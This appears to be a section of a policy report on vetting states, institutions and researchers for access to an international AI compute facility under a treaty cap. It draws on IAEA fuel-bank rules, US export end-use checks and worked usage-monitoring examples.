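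Closer scrutiny can also do harm. Chamberlain's constituent, a Syrian academic renewing his visa, missed his father's funeral while he waited for permission to travel. Officials told him he would have to restart both his visa and ATAS applications if he left the country. Leading universities told Chamberlain that some researchers had withdrawn and gone to other countries.

The largest body of evidence on discrimination comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute economic espionage and related offences. In a 2021 investigation, MIT Technology Review found that nearly nine in ten of the defendants it could identify were of Chinese heritage and that courts had convicted only about a quarter of them by then. In many of the cases against academics, prosecutors alleged undisclosed ties but not spying. When the department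 ended the programme, its head of national security said he had seen no sign of racial bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 American academics of Chinese descent and found that 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. An organisation that campaigns for Asian American scholars helped run the survey, so worried academics may have been more likely to answer. The pandemic and better-paid jobs in China would also have encouraged some people to leave. Even so, 61% is a high figure for people with established careers, and the facility would recruit from the same group.

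The usual alternative is to judge people by what they do and whom they work for. The Dutch government has moved toward this approach because of Dutch law. The governing coalition had agreed to screen only researchers from outside the EU, but the education minister concluded that limiting the screening to them wouldn't survive a legal challenge.

Judging affiliation doesn't remove the problem entirely. If all the listed universities are in three countries, most of the people affected will come from those countries. Canadian officials foresaw this before their policy began. FIPA's *Ottawa worried about chill in ethnic communities over research security memos* quotes a May 2023 briefing in which officials expressed "strong concern about a chill" and feared that ethnic communities might become targets. Scrutiny of affiliations can also damage research. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied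 American scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries.

Affiliation is still a better test for the facility than nationality because an applicant can address concerns about it. The Toronto physicist can show her contract, give up the Hefei post or leave the Hefei institute out of the project, but she can't change where she was born. Staff would still use passports to confirm identity and apply any sanctions that bind the facility, but nationality alone shouldn't raise an applicant's level on the scale or send her to a slower queue.

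### One scale for rival members

If the United States and China were both paying members of the facility, adopting either country's list of countries of concern would place the other under suspicion and leave it little reason to keep to the cap. Using both lists would exclude most of the world's AI researchers.

The scale avoids this only if staff apply it to everyone. Before agreeing on a criterion, each member could test it on ten of its own institutions. A rule that excluded any university with a defence laboratory, for example, would exclude MIT as well as Beihang. The American delegates would probably then suggest assessing the research group instead of the university, which the Chinese delegates would also want. Members are likely to write fairer rules if they don't yet know whom the rules will affect.

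Members could also agree to give ties to some government bodies more weight than ties to others. The easiest grounds to defend are those that follow from the cap, such as tasking by an agency, in any country, that has attempted a forbidden training run. Military tasking is harder to defend as a ground because the treaty from Scher and colleagues limits the size of training runs, and an army could want a small model for routine work such as ordering spare parts. If members want a civilian facility, they have to write that into its rules, and the restriction would then apply to their own armies.

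Rival members could help vet each other's applicants. American intelligence agencies probably know more about Chinese military laboratories than neutral staff could learn, and the same is probably true of Chinese agencies and American laboratories. The facility could let any member submit evidence about an applicant's ties, and give the applicant a copy wherever possible. Members will often refuse to reveal their sources. Staff could treat an unsourced claim as a reason to ask the applicant more questions, but shouldn't raise the level until they have found evidence of their own. Otherwise a member could block a competitor's best laboratory by making a claim it never has to prove.

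## Vetting a state that applies

When a health ministry applies to train a model on medical records, staff don't need to check its legal existence or trace its owners, as they would for a company. They still need to know whether the state is keeping to the cap, whether the ministry is applying for itself or for another part of the government, and who will use the machines and the finished model. They also have less power over a state than over a company. Courts can punish a company that lies, but a government can change its own laws and refuse to let inspectors into the country.

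The best precedents come from nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps its member states use nuclear technology and inspects them to check that they aren't diverting it to weapons. It has one scheme with strict conditions for states and another with almost none.

### The uranium bank

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is not enriched enough for a bomb. But a plant that makes LEU could later make bomb material, so many governments would rather see countries new to nuclear power buy their fuel than build such plants. The buyers worry that a supplier will cut them off in a political dispute. The IAEA's LEU bank, a reserve of 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan, is meant to reassure them. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that 60 to 80 tonnes is roughly enough to fill a typical reactor once.

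The IAEA sets five conditions, and a state must meet all of them:

1. Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
2. The state can't get LEU on the market, from another state or by any other means.
3. The IAEA's latest annual inspection report concludes that the state has not diverted any declared nuclear material.
4. The IAEA's Board of Governors is not considering any issue about safeguards, the agency's system of inspections and accounting, in that state.
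5. The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear activities and will cover the LEU from the bank.

The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank and signs a supply agreement. The buyer may use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor, and never for a military purpose. It may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the IAEA agrees.

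The procedure also restricts the governments that sit on the 35-member Board. They approved the conditions in advance, and the IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets them and keeps the Board informed. The Board had set up a similar procedure in 2009 for a 120-tonne reserve in Russia. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* reports that the Board's resolution ended "case-by-case" authorisation. The IAEA owns the uranium in its own bank, according to the founding document quoted in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2016/2001* (2016), so it doesn't have to find a willing supplier during a crisis.

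The governors still have some influence, because a state is ineligible while the Board is considering a safeguards issue there. Governments that get an issue onto the agenda can therefore hold up a sale without a vote on the sale itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the American organisation that pledged the bank's first $50 million, describes the Director General as a neutral third party but concedes that states the IAEA has criticised, such as Iran, may not see him that way.

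The bank opened in December 2019. In The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the plant that stores the uranium reports that no one had requested any since. A reserve can reassure buyers without anyone drawing on it, but no Director General has had to apply the conditions to a state that badly wanted fuel, so nobody knows whether the governors would interfere in the decision. The compute facility would face such decisions all the time, since under a cap it would be an ordinary source of computing power rather than a last resort.

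### What the conditions miss

In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2009), Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, criticised a draft of the conditions, doubting that the Director General could judge why a supply had stopped. The IAEA doesn't know what private fuel contracts contain, and the parties usually leave disputes to a three-judge tribunal, which can take months or years. The facility can avoid this difficulty by not asking why a state can't get computing power elsewhere.

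His objection to the word "declared" is more serious for a cap on AI training. If inspectors found a secret stock of uranium and placed it under safeguards, their next report could still conclude that the state hadn't diverted any declared material, even if nobody had explained where the stock came from. The Board later tightened other parts of the draft, for instance by requiring a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but kept this wording. A state with 5,000 registered chips and 2,000 hidden ones could pass the same test at the facility, because all 5,000 registered chips would be where they should be. The facility should also require that inspectors have found no sign of undeclared chips or training runs.

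The requirement for a comprehensive safeguards agreement excludes India, which has placed only some of its reactors under safeguards. India voted for the bank anyway, and an American official told Horner that India's nuclear programme was too large to need the bank. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty also doesn't require such agreements of the five nuclear powers it recognises, which include the United States and China. The AI facility couldn't exempt the United States and China in the same way, because they would probably be its largest applicants as well as its founders.

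Early proposals for fuel banks would have made buyers give up enriching uranium, and many developing countries objected. Eight IAEA governors voted against the Russian reserve, partly because they feared their countries would lose their right to nuclear technology. The plan for the IAEA's own bank promised that buyers would keep the right to build enrichment plants, and no governor voted against it. The compute facility can't make a similar promise, since a state joins by giving up large training runs. A state that had given these up would have good reason to leave if the facility then refused it access.

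### Aid for almost everyone

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme provides equipment, training and advice for work such as breeding crops, controlling tsetse flies and planning nuclear power stations. Every member state is eligible. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had received more than $55 million between 1997 and 2007. All four were under American sanctions as sponsors of terrorism. In 2007 another $6.7 million went to 17 states and territories that had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

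The head of the programme replied that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it, and that involving as many countries as possible was more important than excluding some for political reasons. This reasonably answers the complaint about sanctions, because the auditors used an American list that other members had no duty to follow. Their earlier review had also found nothing sensitive in the vast majority of projects. But the programme also didn't try to limit states that the IAEA itself suspected of breaking their safeguards commitments, and his answer is weaker for those states.

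A programme that accepts nearly every state has to rely on checking the projects. American officials tried to do this from outside the IAEA. The Department of Energy and its laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals from 1998 to 2006, but they had only the title for 1,519 of them. They saw some risk of helping weapons work in 43 proposals, and the IAEA approved 34 of those. The IAEA may have dealt with the risks, but GAO, the US congressional auditor, couldn't tell because the IAEA restricted its access to the internal reviews.

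The facility's staff would need to know much more than a title like "Language model for hospitals", including which records the ministry will use, who will write the code and who will receive the model.

### Promises between governments

In 2011 Britain and its partners proposed a way to protect ordinary nuclear fuel contracts from political interference. The IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) contains their model agreement between a supplier state, a recipient state and the IAEA. The supplier would promise not to suspend or revoke the export licence unless its international obligations or published licensing standards required it. Either government could ask the Director General at any time to confirm that the recipient still met the conditions, and the supplier would have to suspend the licence for as long as he could not confirm this.

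This would prevent a supplier from cutting off a customer over a trade dispute or protecting a friendly government under investigation. One weakness is that a supplier could publish stricter standards after signing.

The recipient government would promise to use the uranium only at a named power station and to keep it there unless the supplier agreed otherwise. It would also accept safeguards and need permission to transfer the uranium to another state. These promises would bind the government even if the buyer was a private company. They would also cover nuclear material made from the uranium and outlast the agreement, which could run for no more than three years. If the government broke any of these promises, the supplier could demand everything back.

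For the facility, a similar promise should cover copies of a model, modified versions of it, and other models trained on its answers. A model is harder to get back than uranium, because a state can return the weights and keep a copy. For the most sensitive models, the facility could keep the weights on its own machines and let the state use the models there.

### What a state should have to show

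The table applies these precedents to the health ministry, which in this example wants 30,000 GPU-hours, or about 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP on H100s.

| Condition | Nuclear precedent | What the ministry provides | How staff check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good standing under the cap | Latest inspection report, and no issue before the Board | Nothing | They ask the treaty's inspectors for the latest report and for any change since |
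| A named responsible agency | The government signs the agreement | An official with authority to sign, and the budget that pays for the project | They confirm both with the state's contact office and interview the project manager |
| A list of sub-users | A named power station | Two hospitals, a university team and a software contractor | They vet each one as if it had applied itself |
| Acceptance of verification | A comprehensive safeguards agreement | The state's consent to inspection of all its large computing sites | They ask which sites inspectors wanted to visit and whether they got in |
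| No transfer | The ban on passing on uranium | A signed promise covering the model and anything derived from it | They read the contracts with sub-users and monitor downloads |

The list of sub-users matters most because a ministry can apply on behalf of almost anyone. If staff didn't vet the software contractor, a company that had failed the ownership checks could still get access through a government project. The budget can also show who is behind the request. If the defence ministry is paying, staff should treat it as a joint applicant and record the tie as they would for a university or firm. The request might still be acceptable, for example if the compute is for military hospitals.

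Staff should recheck the state's standing before each release of computing time, because an annual inspection report can be almost a year old and a state can hide many chips in that time.

### Automatic access or a decision each time

Fixed conditions let a state that meets them plan on having access. It can give up its own chips knowing that its hospitals will still have computing time, and a rival can't delay its request as leverage in a vote on something else. But fixed conditions also limit how staff can respond when they see something that nobody thought of when writing them.

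In 2006, the IAEA used its discretion to refuse Iran's request to the technical cooperation programme for help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak. Iran said the reactor would produce medical isotopes, but the United States and other members pointed out that it could also produce plutonium for weapons. If every request from an eligible member had been approved automatically, the agency would have had to help.

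The facility could refuse a project without excluding the state that proposed it, as the IAEA did when it turned down the reactor but kept Iran in the programme. A state that met the five conditions would have a right to apply and would get automatic access for runs below 10^22 FLOP, which the treaty from Scher and colleagues leaves unrestricted. For larger runs, staff could refuse a project on grounds published in advance, and would have to give written reasons by a deadline.

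Members could still present a political objection as a technical one, but they would have to do so project by project, and the state could change the project and apply again. The automatic part would need an annual total for each state, because otherwise a government could split a large run among its ministries.

### Tiers of membership

A facility can offer states different levels of access. In the European "CERN for AI" that Petropoulos and colleagues propose, full members would vote and could use the models with the highest security rating, while partial members would be limited to cloud-based products and non-sensitive basic research. Both would pay, though full members would pay much more, and both might have to meet standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. The founders would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

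These tests suit a club of allies, but a cap also has to attract states the founders distrust. The facility could base its tiers on verification instead. A state that accepted the cap but was still negotiating over inspections could use the machines for small runs, and would get full access once inspectors completed a first round of visits. The uranium bank has no such intermediate stage, so a country in India's position gains no access by placing one more reactor under safeguards.

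Basing the tiers on payment would cause other problems. According to GAO, 62 states failed to pay their full expected share of the IAEA's technical cooperation fund in 2007, and 47 of them paid nothing. If the facility suspended every state that was behind on its payments, it could lose dozens of members for reasons unrelated to AI.

Petropoulos and colleagues also suggest that an existing member act as "champion" for each country that wants to join, and handle the talks before all the members vote. The champion could help by explaining the rules, but it shouldn't do the vetting, because it will often be the candidate's ally. They also propose penalties for misconduct: suspended voting rights, restricted access and, at the most severe, expulsion. A facility under a cap should be very slow to expel anyone, because a state that has lost its access has less reason to obey the cap.

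### A government that vouches falsely

A member state sponsors a robotics company and certifies that the company works only for itself. The company receives 60,000 GPU-hours. After it has used 45,000, staff discover that the company is training a model for a government outside the treaty, which is paying the company's bills. They close the account and save the remaining 15,000 hours, but the company may already have handed over a working model.

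Under a promise like the one in the British proposal, the sponsor would guarantee how the company used its access, so it would be responsible for any misuse whether or not it had known. Staff would not need to prove what a minister knew, which they could rarely do. But if every such failure led to a heavy penalty, governments would stop sponsoring unfamiliar start-ups, and an official who uncovered a front company would be tempted to keep quiet.

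The penalty should therefore depend on how the government behaved. If it reported the fraud itself and helped to trace the model, it might only have to explain how its check failed. If it signed the certificate without checking, it could lose the right to vouch for two years and pay the facility's staff to vet its applicants instead. If it knew the truth, its own ministries should lose access, and inspectors should investigate whether it also broke the cap.

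The country's other companies and universities should keep their accounts unless staff find evidence against them. They had no part in the false certificate, and under a sixteen-chip limit they may have nowhere else to work. The drawback is that a government that cares little about its researchers would feel less pressure to be honest.

### A state accused but not found in breach

In November 2008, while the IAEA was investigating allegations that Syria had secretly built a nuclear reactor, its members had to decide whether to fund a $350,000 study for a Syrian nuclear power station. The United States, Canada, Australia, France and Britain were among the countries that initially objected, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves technical aid to Syria*.

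Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General of the IAEA, answered that countries are innocent until proven guilty. According to Dawn, he warned that blocking the study on political grounds would damage the IAEA's credibility with developing countries and discourage other states under investigation from cooperating.

After three days the objectors gave way. In return, according to a leaked American cable, the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/TACC Wrap-Up* (2008), IAEA staff would monitor the project closely and ensure that Syria used any equipment only for its intended purpose. The objectors could also reopen the question "in the light of further developments".

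James Acton, a physicist who works on disarmament, thought ElBaradei had reversed the burden of proof. In Arms Control Wonk's *Can the IAEA Suspend Assistance to Syria?* (2008), he pointed out that Syria's safeguards agreement let the Board act if the IAEA couldn't verify that nuclear material had stayed out of weapons, even without proof that Syria had diverted any. But Acton concluded that the IAEA could suspend aid only after formally finding Syria in non-compliance. He argued that aid could stop right after such a finding because Syria had already had a reasonable time to correct the problem, though he expected others to say that Syria must get more time. The Board made the finding in June 2011, more than two and a half years after the dispute.

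The uranium bank's conditions would have produced the opposite result, because an open issue before the Board is enough to stop a sale. At the AI facility, that rule would let members block a rival by making an accusation and keeping the case open, while the rule for technical aid would let a guilty state carry on for years.

Carrying on is riskier than it looks, because a state can move computing work from one machine to another. If a state with hidden chips moved 690,000 GPU-hours of weather forecasting to the facility, inspectors there would see only the forecasting, but the state would free the same number of hours at home. On H100s, those hours would provide about 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the treaty bans training.

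The facility could instead limit an accused state's use without cutting it off. An accusation from another member would have no effect until the treaty's inspectors found specific evidence worth investigating. They could then cap the whole country's use at its level over the previous twelve months, so that it couldn't move more work to the facility. Current projects would continue.

The limit would lapse after 90 days unless the inspectors renewed it and gave their reasons in writing. They could renew it for as long as the state kept them out of a suspected site, but not because they were short of staff.

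## Checking the declared use before and after admission

Staff may know who an applicant is, who owns it and which governments it answers to without knowing whether it will use the facility as declared. Export-control officials face the same problem when a foreign buyer says a machine will make car parts. They ask for a written promise, sometimes visit the buyer before granting a licence, and sometimes visit again after delivery. They call these inquiries end-use checks.

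### How an end-use check works

In an end-user statement, the buyer names the goods, says who will use them and for what, and promises in writing not to pass them on without permission. For many licensed American exports to China worth more than $50,000, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce issues the statement, so a government backs the buyer's promise. A statement proves little on its own, but an inspector can compare it with what she finds.

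BIS, the American export-control agency, carries out two kinds of check. A pre-licence check establishes whether the buyer is genuine before anything ships. A post-shipment verification establishes whether the goods are where they should be and whether the buyer is using them as declared. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) divides the work into five steps:

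1. A specialist searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, and proposes which ones to check.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and colleagues arrange the visit with the American embassy.
3. An export control officer, usually one posted abroad, visits the buyer, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating within five days. A supervisor makes the final decision.
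5. If the result is bad, the specialist starts the follow-up.

A check can receive one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying fully, and "unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or nobody could find it.

Advance notice of an inspection gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The brokers accused of diverting American servers through Southeast Asia allegedly used that time to fill a warehouse with dummy servers.

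### When a check fails or can't take place

After an unfavourable or unverified check, the specialist puts the buyer on an internal watch list, which leads to closer scrutiny of future licence applications. If the check was unfavourable, the specialist also opens a lead for investigators. If it was unverified, the specialist can also nominate the buyer for the public Unverified List.

Exporters can still sell to a company on the Unverified List, but they can't use licence exceptions and must file export information electronically. If the goods need no licence, the exporter must first get a signed statement from the buyer. *Exports restricted to 18 entities added to Unverified List*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a batch added in April 2025 that included six parties in Finland and one in Britain. BIS removed five others from the list at the same time, three of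 them in China.

The Entity List is much harsher. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS added 26 companies and people to it in one batch, some of them for evading end-use checks. They need a licence for any item covered by the export regulations, and BIS refuses these licences by default.

Sometimes a company would accept a check but its government blocks it. Under a policy of October 2022, BIS can put a company on the Unverified List if its government has blocked a check for 60 days, and can start moving it to the Entity List after another 60 days. That December, BIS moved several Russian companies to the Entity List on these grounds. It also took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List after the Chinese government had allowed visits. The policy seems to have worked on China, although it punishes companies for something that only their governments can change.

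The facility should keep the three ratings, because a researcher whom staff couldn't check is in a different position from one who lied to them. If an applicant's home state blocks a visit, staff could look for other evidence and meanwhile limit them to 6,900 GPU-hours a year, the allowance suggested earlier for companies whose owners staff can't trace.

### What the checks have found

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, roughly one for every 565 licence applications. The annual report doesn't include how many checks went badly or which countries delay visits. A 2025 law requires yearly reports to congressional committees on end-use checks, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information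 to Congress* (2025), so better figures may follow.

The most recent breakdown covers 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that BIS linked mainly to Russia or Belarus. The State Department's separate programme for weapons and other defence exports, Blue Lantern, has much worse results. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find continued problems* gives the programme's 2024 figure, and the firm's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements* gives the 2025 figure.

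| Checks | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, Russia and Belarus, 2022–23 | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Blue Lantern, cases closed in 2024 | – | More than one-third | – |
| Blue Lantern, cases closed in 2025 | – | Less than one-third | – |

Officials choose these cases because they look risky, so neither programme shows how common cheating is among ordinary buyers. For every Russia-related check that found a violation, more than two were inconclusive. The facility should expect many inconclusive checks too, and decide beforehand how to handle them.

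Few people do this work. BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Officers abroad carried out about 88% of that year's checks, so if there were 12 throughout, each did about 135 on average, or two to three a week. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* reports a later request for 40 more. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which many smuggled AI chips are thought to pass.

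A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), looked at China and Hong Kong. It counted 174 post-shipment checks in the 2024 fiscal year against nearly 1.8 million exports, or about one check for every 10,000 exports. Of the 642 checks that BIS selected over five years, 99 were still open in its case system. Nobody had carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of all this from the auditors, partly because the case system can't send reminders.

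Follow-up was poor in the Russian cases as well. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 led to no entry on the watch list, and one entry took 706 days. One officer recommended a company for the Unverified List after finding that it had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be receiving goods, but no specialist nominated it. Specialists had also left shipping records or other evidence out of the case system for 111 of the 157 checks the auditors examined, so supervisors often approved ratings without seeing the evidence for them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

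Neither audit reports separately on AI chips, and IAPS thinks BIS probably makes very few routine checks on them. The best-documented visit was to Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company. Officials made it with the Singaporean authorities in June 2025 and interviewed the executive Alice Huang, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Commerce didn't put the company on the Entity List until 17 months later.

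There may have been other visits like it. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, a former official says that officers found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites where Nvidia chips had been delivered, and that "nothing happened". In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, unnamed sources accuse the Commerce Secretary of obstructing such cases, an accusation his spokesman calls "completely false". The sources' claims remain unproven, but the audits, which rest on records, found the same weakness on a smaller scale, with nobody acting on what inspectors had found during their visits.

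### Vetting once and then trusting

Checking individual shipments is slow for a buyer who orders every month. Since 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has offered an alternative through its validated end-user programme. A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments examines a company in depth, and suppliers can then ship approved goods to it without a new licence each time. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (BIS, 2024) opened the programme to data centres in October 2024. The data centre had to agree to on-site inspections, and the host government might also have to give assurances.

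The Bureau of Industry and Security set much more detailed conditions in January 2025. The table lists the main ones, from *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, with suggestions for what the facility could ask of a university or company that uses it regularly.

| Subject | Condition for a data centre | Equivalent for a regular user |
|---|---|---|
| Military ties | None with the military or military-intelligence users defined in the export rules, including joint research | A full list of such ties, for staff to place on the scale of state affiliation |
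| Ownership | No control or influence from China or other restricted countries; report stakes and debts held there | A current ownership chart and all large loans |
| Passing chips on | None to restricted parties without permission | No sharing of accounts |
| Forbidden uses | No training of the most advanced models outside trusted countries without permission; no support for human rights abuses | No work outside the approved projects |
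| Reports | A count of chips at every site each February and August, including lost and resold ones | A half-yearly list of projects, members and funders |
| Moving | For companies approved to operate in several countries, 60 days' notice before moving chips between them | Notice before a project or model changes hands |
| Security | Yearly certification by an accredited outside assessor | An occasional outside audit of how the institution manages accounts |
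| Staff | Background checks; no former employees of restricted governments or sanctioned organisations | Identity checks for everyone with an account |
| Records | Keep for five years and show on request | The same |
| Penalty | Loss of status in one country or worldwide | Loss of the faster route |

These conditions were probably never properly tested. They were part of a larger rule on AI chips that BIS said in May 2025 it wouldn't enforce, and the November 2026 rule abolished the data-centre programme. They are still a useful list of what a government wanted to know before it would stop checking every order.

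This kind of trust suits a university better than a small company. A university may run thirty projects at the facility in a year, with much the same research office, accounts and funding rules behind each. Facility staff could examine these once, renew the approval every two years and use the time saved to check the projects themselves. A start-up with one project would not benefit, because it has no second application to speed up.

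An institution may behave well until it is admitted and then stop being careful. The American conditions relied heavily on companies reporting their own failures, so the facility would need to fully check a few approved projects chosen at random.

An approved user also needs some protection against a change of policy. In August 2025 the American committee removed the Chinese operations of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix from the general programme, according to the Federal Register. BIS describes the arrangement for foreign-owned chip factories in China as a loophole that it closed, so its objection was to the policy rather than to the factories' conduct. A country that had given up its own chips in exchange for access would be more worried by such a change. The facility should withdraw approved status only on grounds it has published, and let current projects finish unless they are the reason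 for the withdrawal.

### Testing a project before admission

**The project statement** replaces the end-user statement. A statement such as "AI research for the legal sector" is no use to staff because nothing the applicant did later could contradict it. A testable statement would give the type and size of the model, the amount of training data, a rough monthly plan of GPU-hours, the people involved, the funder, and who will receive the finished model.

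Suppose a university group wants to train a language model to summarise court judgments in 24 languages. The model will have 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and will learn from 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The group asks for 24,000 GPU-hours over twelve months.

**Staff can estimate what this should need.** A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter per token:

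6 × (1.5 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 9 × 10^21 FLOP

At about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour, the final run would take about 6,250 GPU-hours. Egan and Heim's multiple of two to four, which allows for trial runs, gives a total of 12,500 to 25,000 GPU-hours. The request is near the top of that range, so staff might ask how many trial runs the group has planned.

A request for 80,000 hours would need a much better explanation. So would a request for 3,000, which is too few to train the model and may mean the group is getting the rest of its computing power somewhere it hasn't mentioned. The estimate is less reliable for unusual designs. A dishonest applicant can also start from the hours it wants and invent a model that would need them, so a request that matches the estimate doesn't show that the project is real.

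An interview can help staff judge whether a group plans to do the work it declared. It serves the same purpose as the pre-licence visit, and staff can hold it by video in an hour. They could ask the person who will write the code why the group chose that size of model and what it will do if the first run fails. The tiers suggested earlier require an interview above 25,000 GPU-hours. Below that, staff could interview a random sample of applicants and any whose figures don't fit the declared use. Staff would rarely need to travel, because the chips are at the facility. A visit to the applicant can only show that the people and the laboratory exist, which the contact office in the home state could confirm.

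**The home institution** should then confirm in writing that it knows about the project and that its contract with the project lead runs past the end of the award. It should also state who is paying for the project and who will own the model. Its research office shouldn't have to promise that nobody will misuse the machines, because it can't know that and would sign anyway.

### What changes when nothing is shipped

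IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three questions: whether chips are still where they should be, whether the people using them are legitimate, and whether the use is allowed. Export officers spend much of their time on the first question, which the facility's staff can answer by checking the chips on site.

The facility would also have a continuous record of how much everyone uses. BIS checks about one export to China in 10,000, while the facility would bill every account for every hour. Staff would see that an account used 400 GPU-hours last week, which login it came from, and who paid, and they could suspend the account within minutes. But in the Megaspeed case, Commerce took 17 months over a decision that needed no new technology, and a facility whose members argued over each suspension could be just as slow.

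The records don't show who is at the keyboard. An approved researcher can lend her security key to a colleague, or let a stranger control her laptop from another country, as the hosts of the North Korean laptop farms did.

The facility also can't see how a finished model is used once the user downloads it. Finding out then requires the same methods used to check on exported machines. For models trained with more than 25,000 GPU-hours, the contract could require users to report where the model is running a year later and to accept a visit. This would mostly catch careless people, since a user can keep a second copy hidden from visitors.

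### Checks after admission

The facility should automatically check names against the exclusion lists every day, since it or a government can add a name at any time. Every six months, the project lead and the home institution would confirm that the statement is still accurate or update it. Every account would need a full renewal after twelve months, and projects above 25,000 GPU-hours would also need a short review before each new release of GPU time. Renewal dates should be spread over the year so that staff don't get too many forms at once.

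Users also have to report changes between these dates. They should give advance notice of changes they control, such as selling the company, transferring the model or accepting money from a new funder. For changes they may not control, such as a team member resigning, a deadline of five working days afterwards is reasonable.

Some users will forget, and some will keep quiet on purpose. Staff can detect some of these cases from account and billing records without looking at users' code or data. The thresholds below are only a starting point.

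| Record | Trigger | First step |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | More than twice the planned amount in a week | Ask the project lead for an explanation within three working days |
| Logins | First login from a country not on the form | Ask the user to confirm it, and repeat the identity check if the stay exceeds two weeks |
| Payments | Money from an account not in the applicant's name | Ask who is paying and why |
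| Funding | The user reports a new funder | Check the name and read the agreement before the money arrives |
| Membership | Half the original team has left | Review the whole application |
| Charges for data transfer | A download large enough to contain the model, months before the planned end | Ask where the copy is going |
| Activity | Use resumes after 90 days without any | Repeat the login checks for every member |

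Staff should compare a group's GPU-hours with its plan, not with the previous week's use. A group may use very few GPU-hours for two months while it prepares data, then use twenty times as many when it starts its main run. Staff don't need to question the increase if the group included it in the plan or updated the plan beforehand.

After a single trigger, staff should normally ask the user about it. If the user doesn't answer, staff could block new jobs and then pause the account. Before pausing it, they should let any running job save its work, because a user who missed an email could otherwise lose weeks of training.

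Staff need deadlines as well. The case system should alert a supervisor when a check is overdue, and shouldn't let anyone close a check without attaching the evidence. If a check is late because the facility is short-staffed, the user's account should stay open.

### A university project that changes hands

Suppose the court-judgments project wins its 24,000 GPU-hours, and the university sells it to a start-up halfway through.

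| Date | Event | What staff see and do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The university applies | The estimate fits. The research office confirms that the university will own the model. |
| 1 March | The account opens for six people | The plan is for about 460 GPU-hours a week. |
| 1 September | After 12,000 hours, the university sells the half-trained model to the start-up, which hires the project lead and two others | They see nothing. The university office that sells inventions didn't know it had to give notice. |
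| 4 September | The facility's quarterly fee arrives from the start-up's bank account | The billing system flags the payer. Staff ask the university to explain. |
| 7 September | The week's use reaches 1,380 hours, three times the plan, and two members log in from a new country | Staff let the current job save its work and pause the account the next morning. |
| 9 September | The university explains and sends the sale contract | Staff close the award and invite the start-up to apply. |
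| 10 September to 6 October | The start-up applies for 16,620 hours: the 10,620 that are left and 6,000 more to extend the training | Staff trace its owners, check its funders and interview the project lead. |
| 7 October | The start-up passes | It gets its own account and a first release of 3,000 hours. |

A sale explains all three signals of early September. A stolen account would too, so staff were right to pause the account before they knew the cause. In the meantime, an unvetted company used 1,380 GPU-hours, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

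The start-up's request for 16,620 GPU-hours would, by itself, call for the middle tier of checks. But the start-up also owns a model on which the university spent 13,380 hours, counting the last week, which brings the total to 30,000, above the threshold for enhanced due diligence. When a model changes hands, the hours already spent on it should count toward the new owner's total. Otherwise a developer could have a series of universities train a model up to the threshold and buy it from each in turn.

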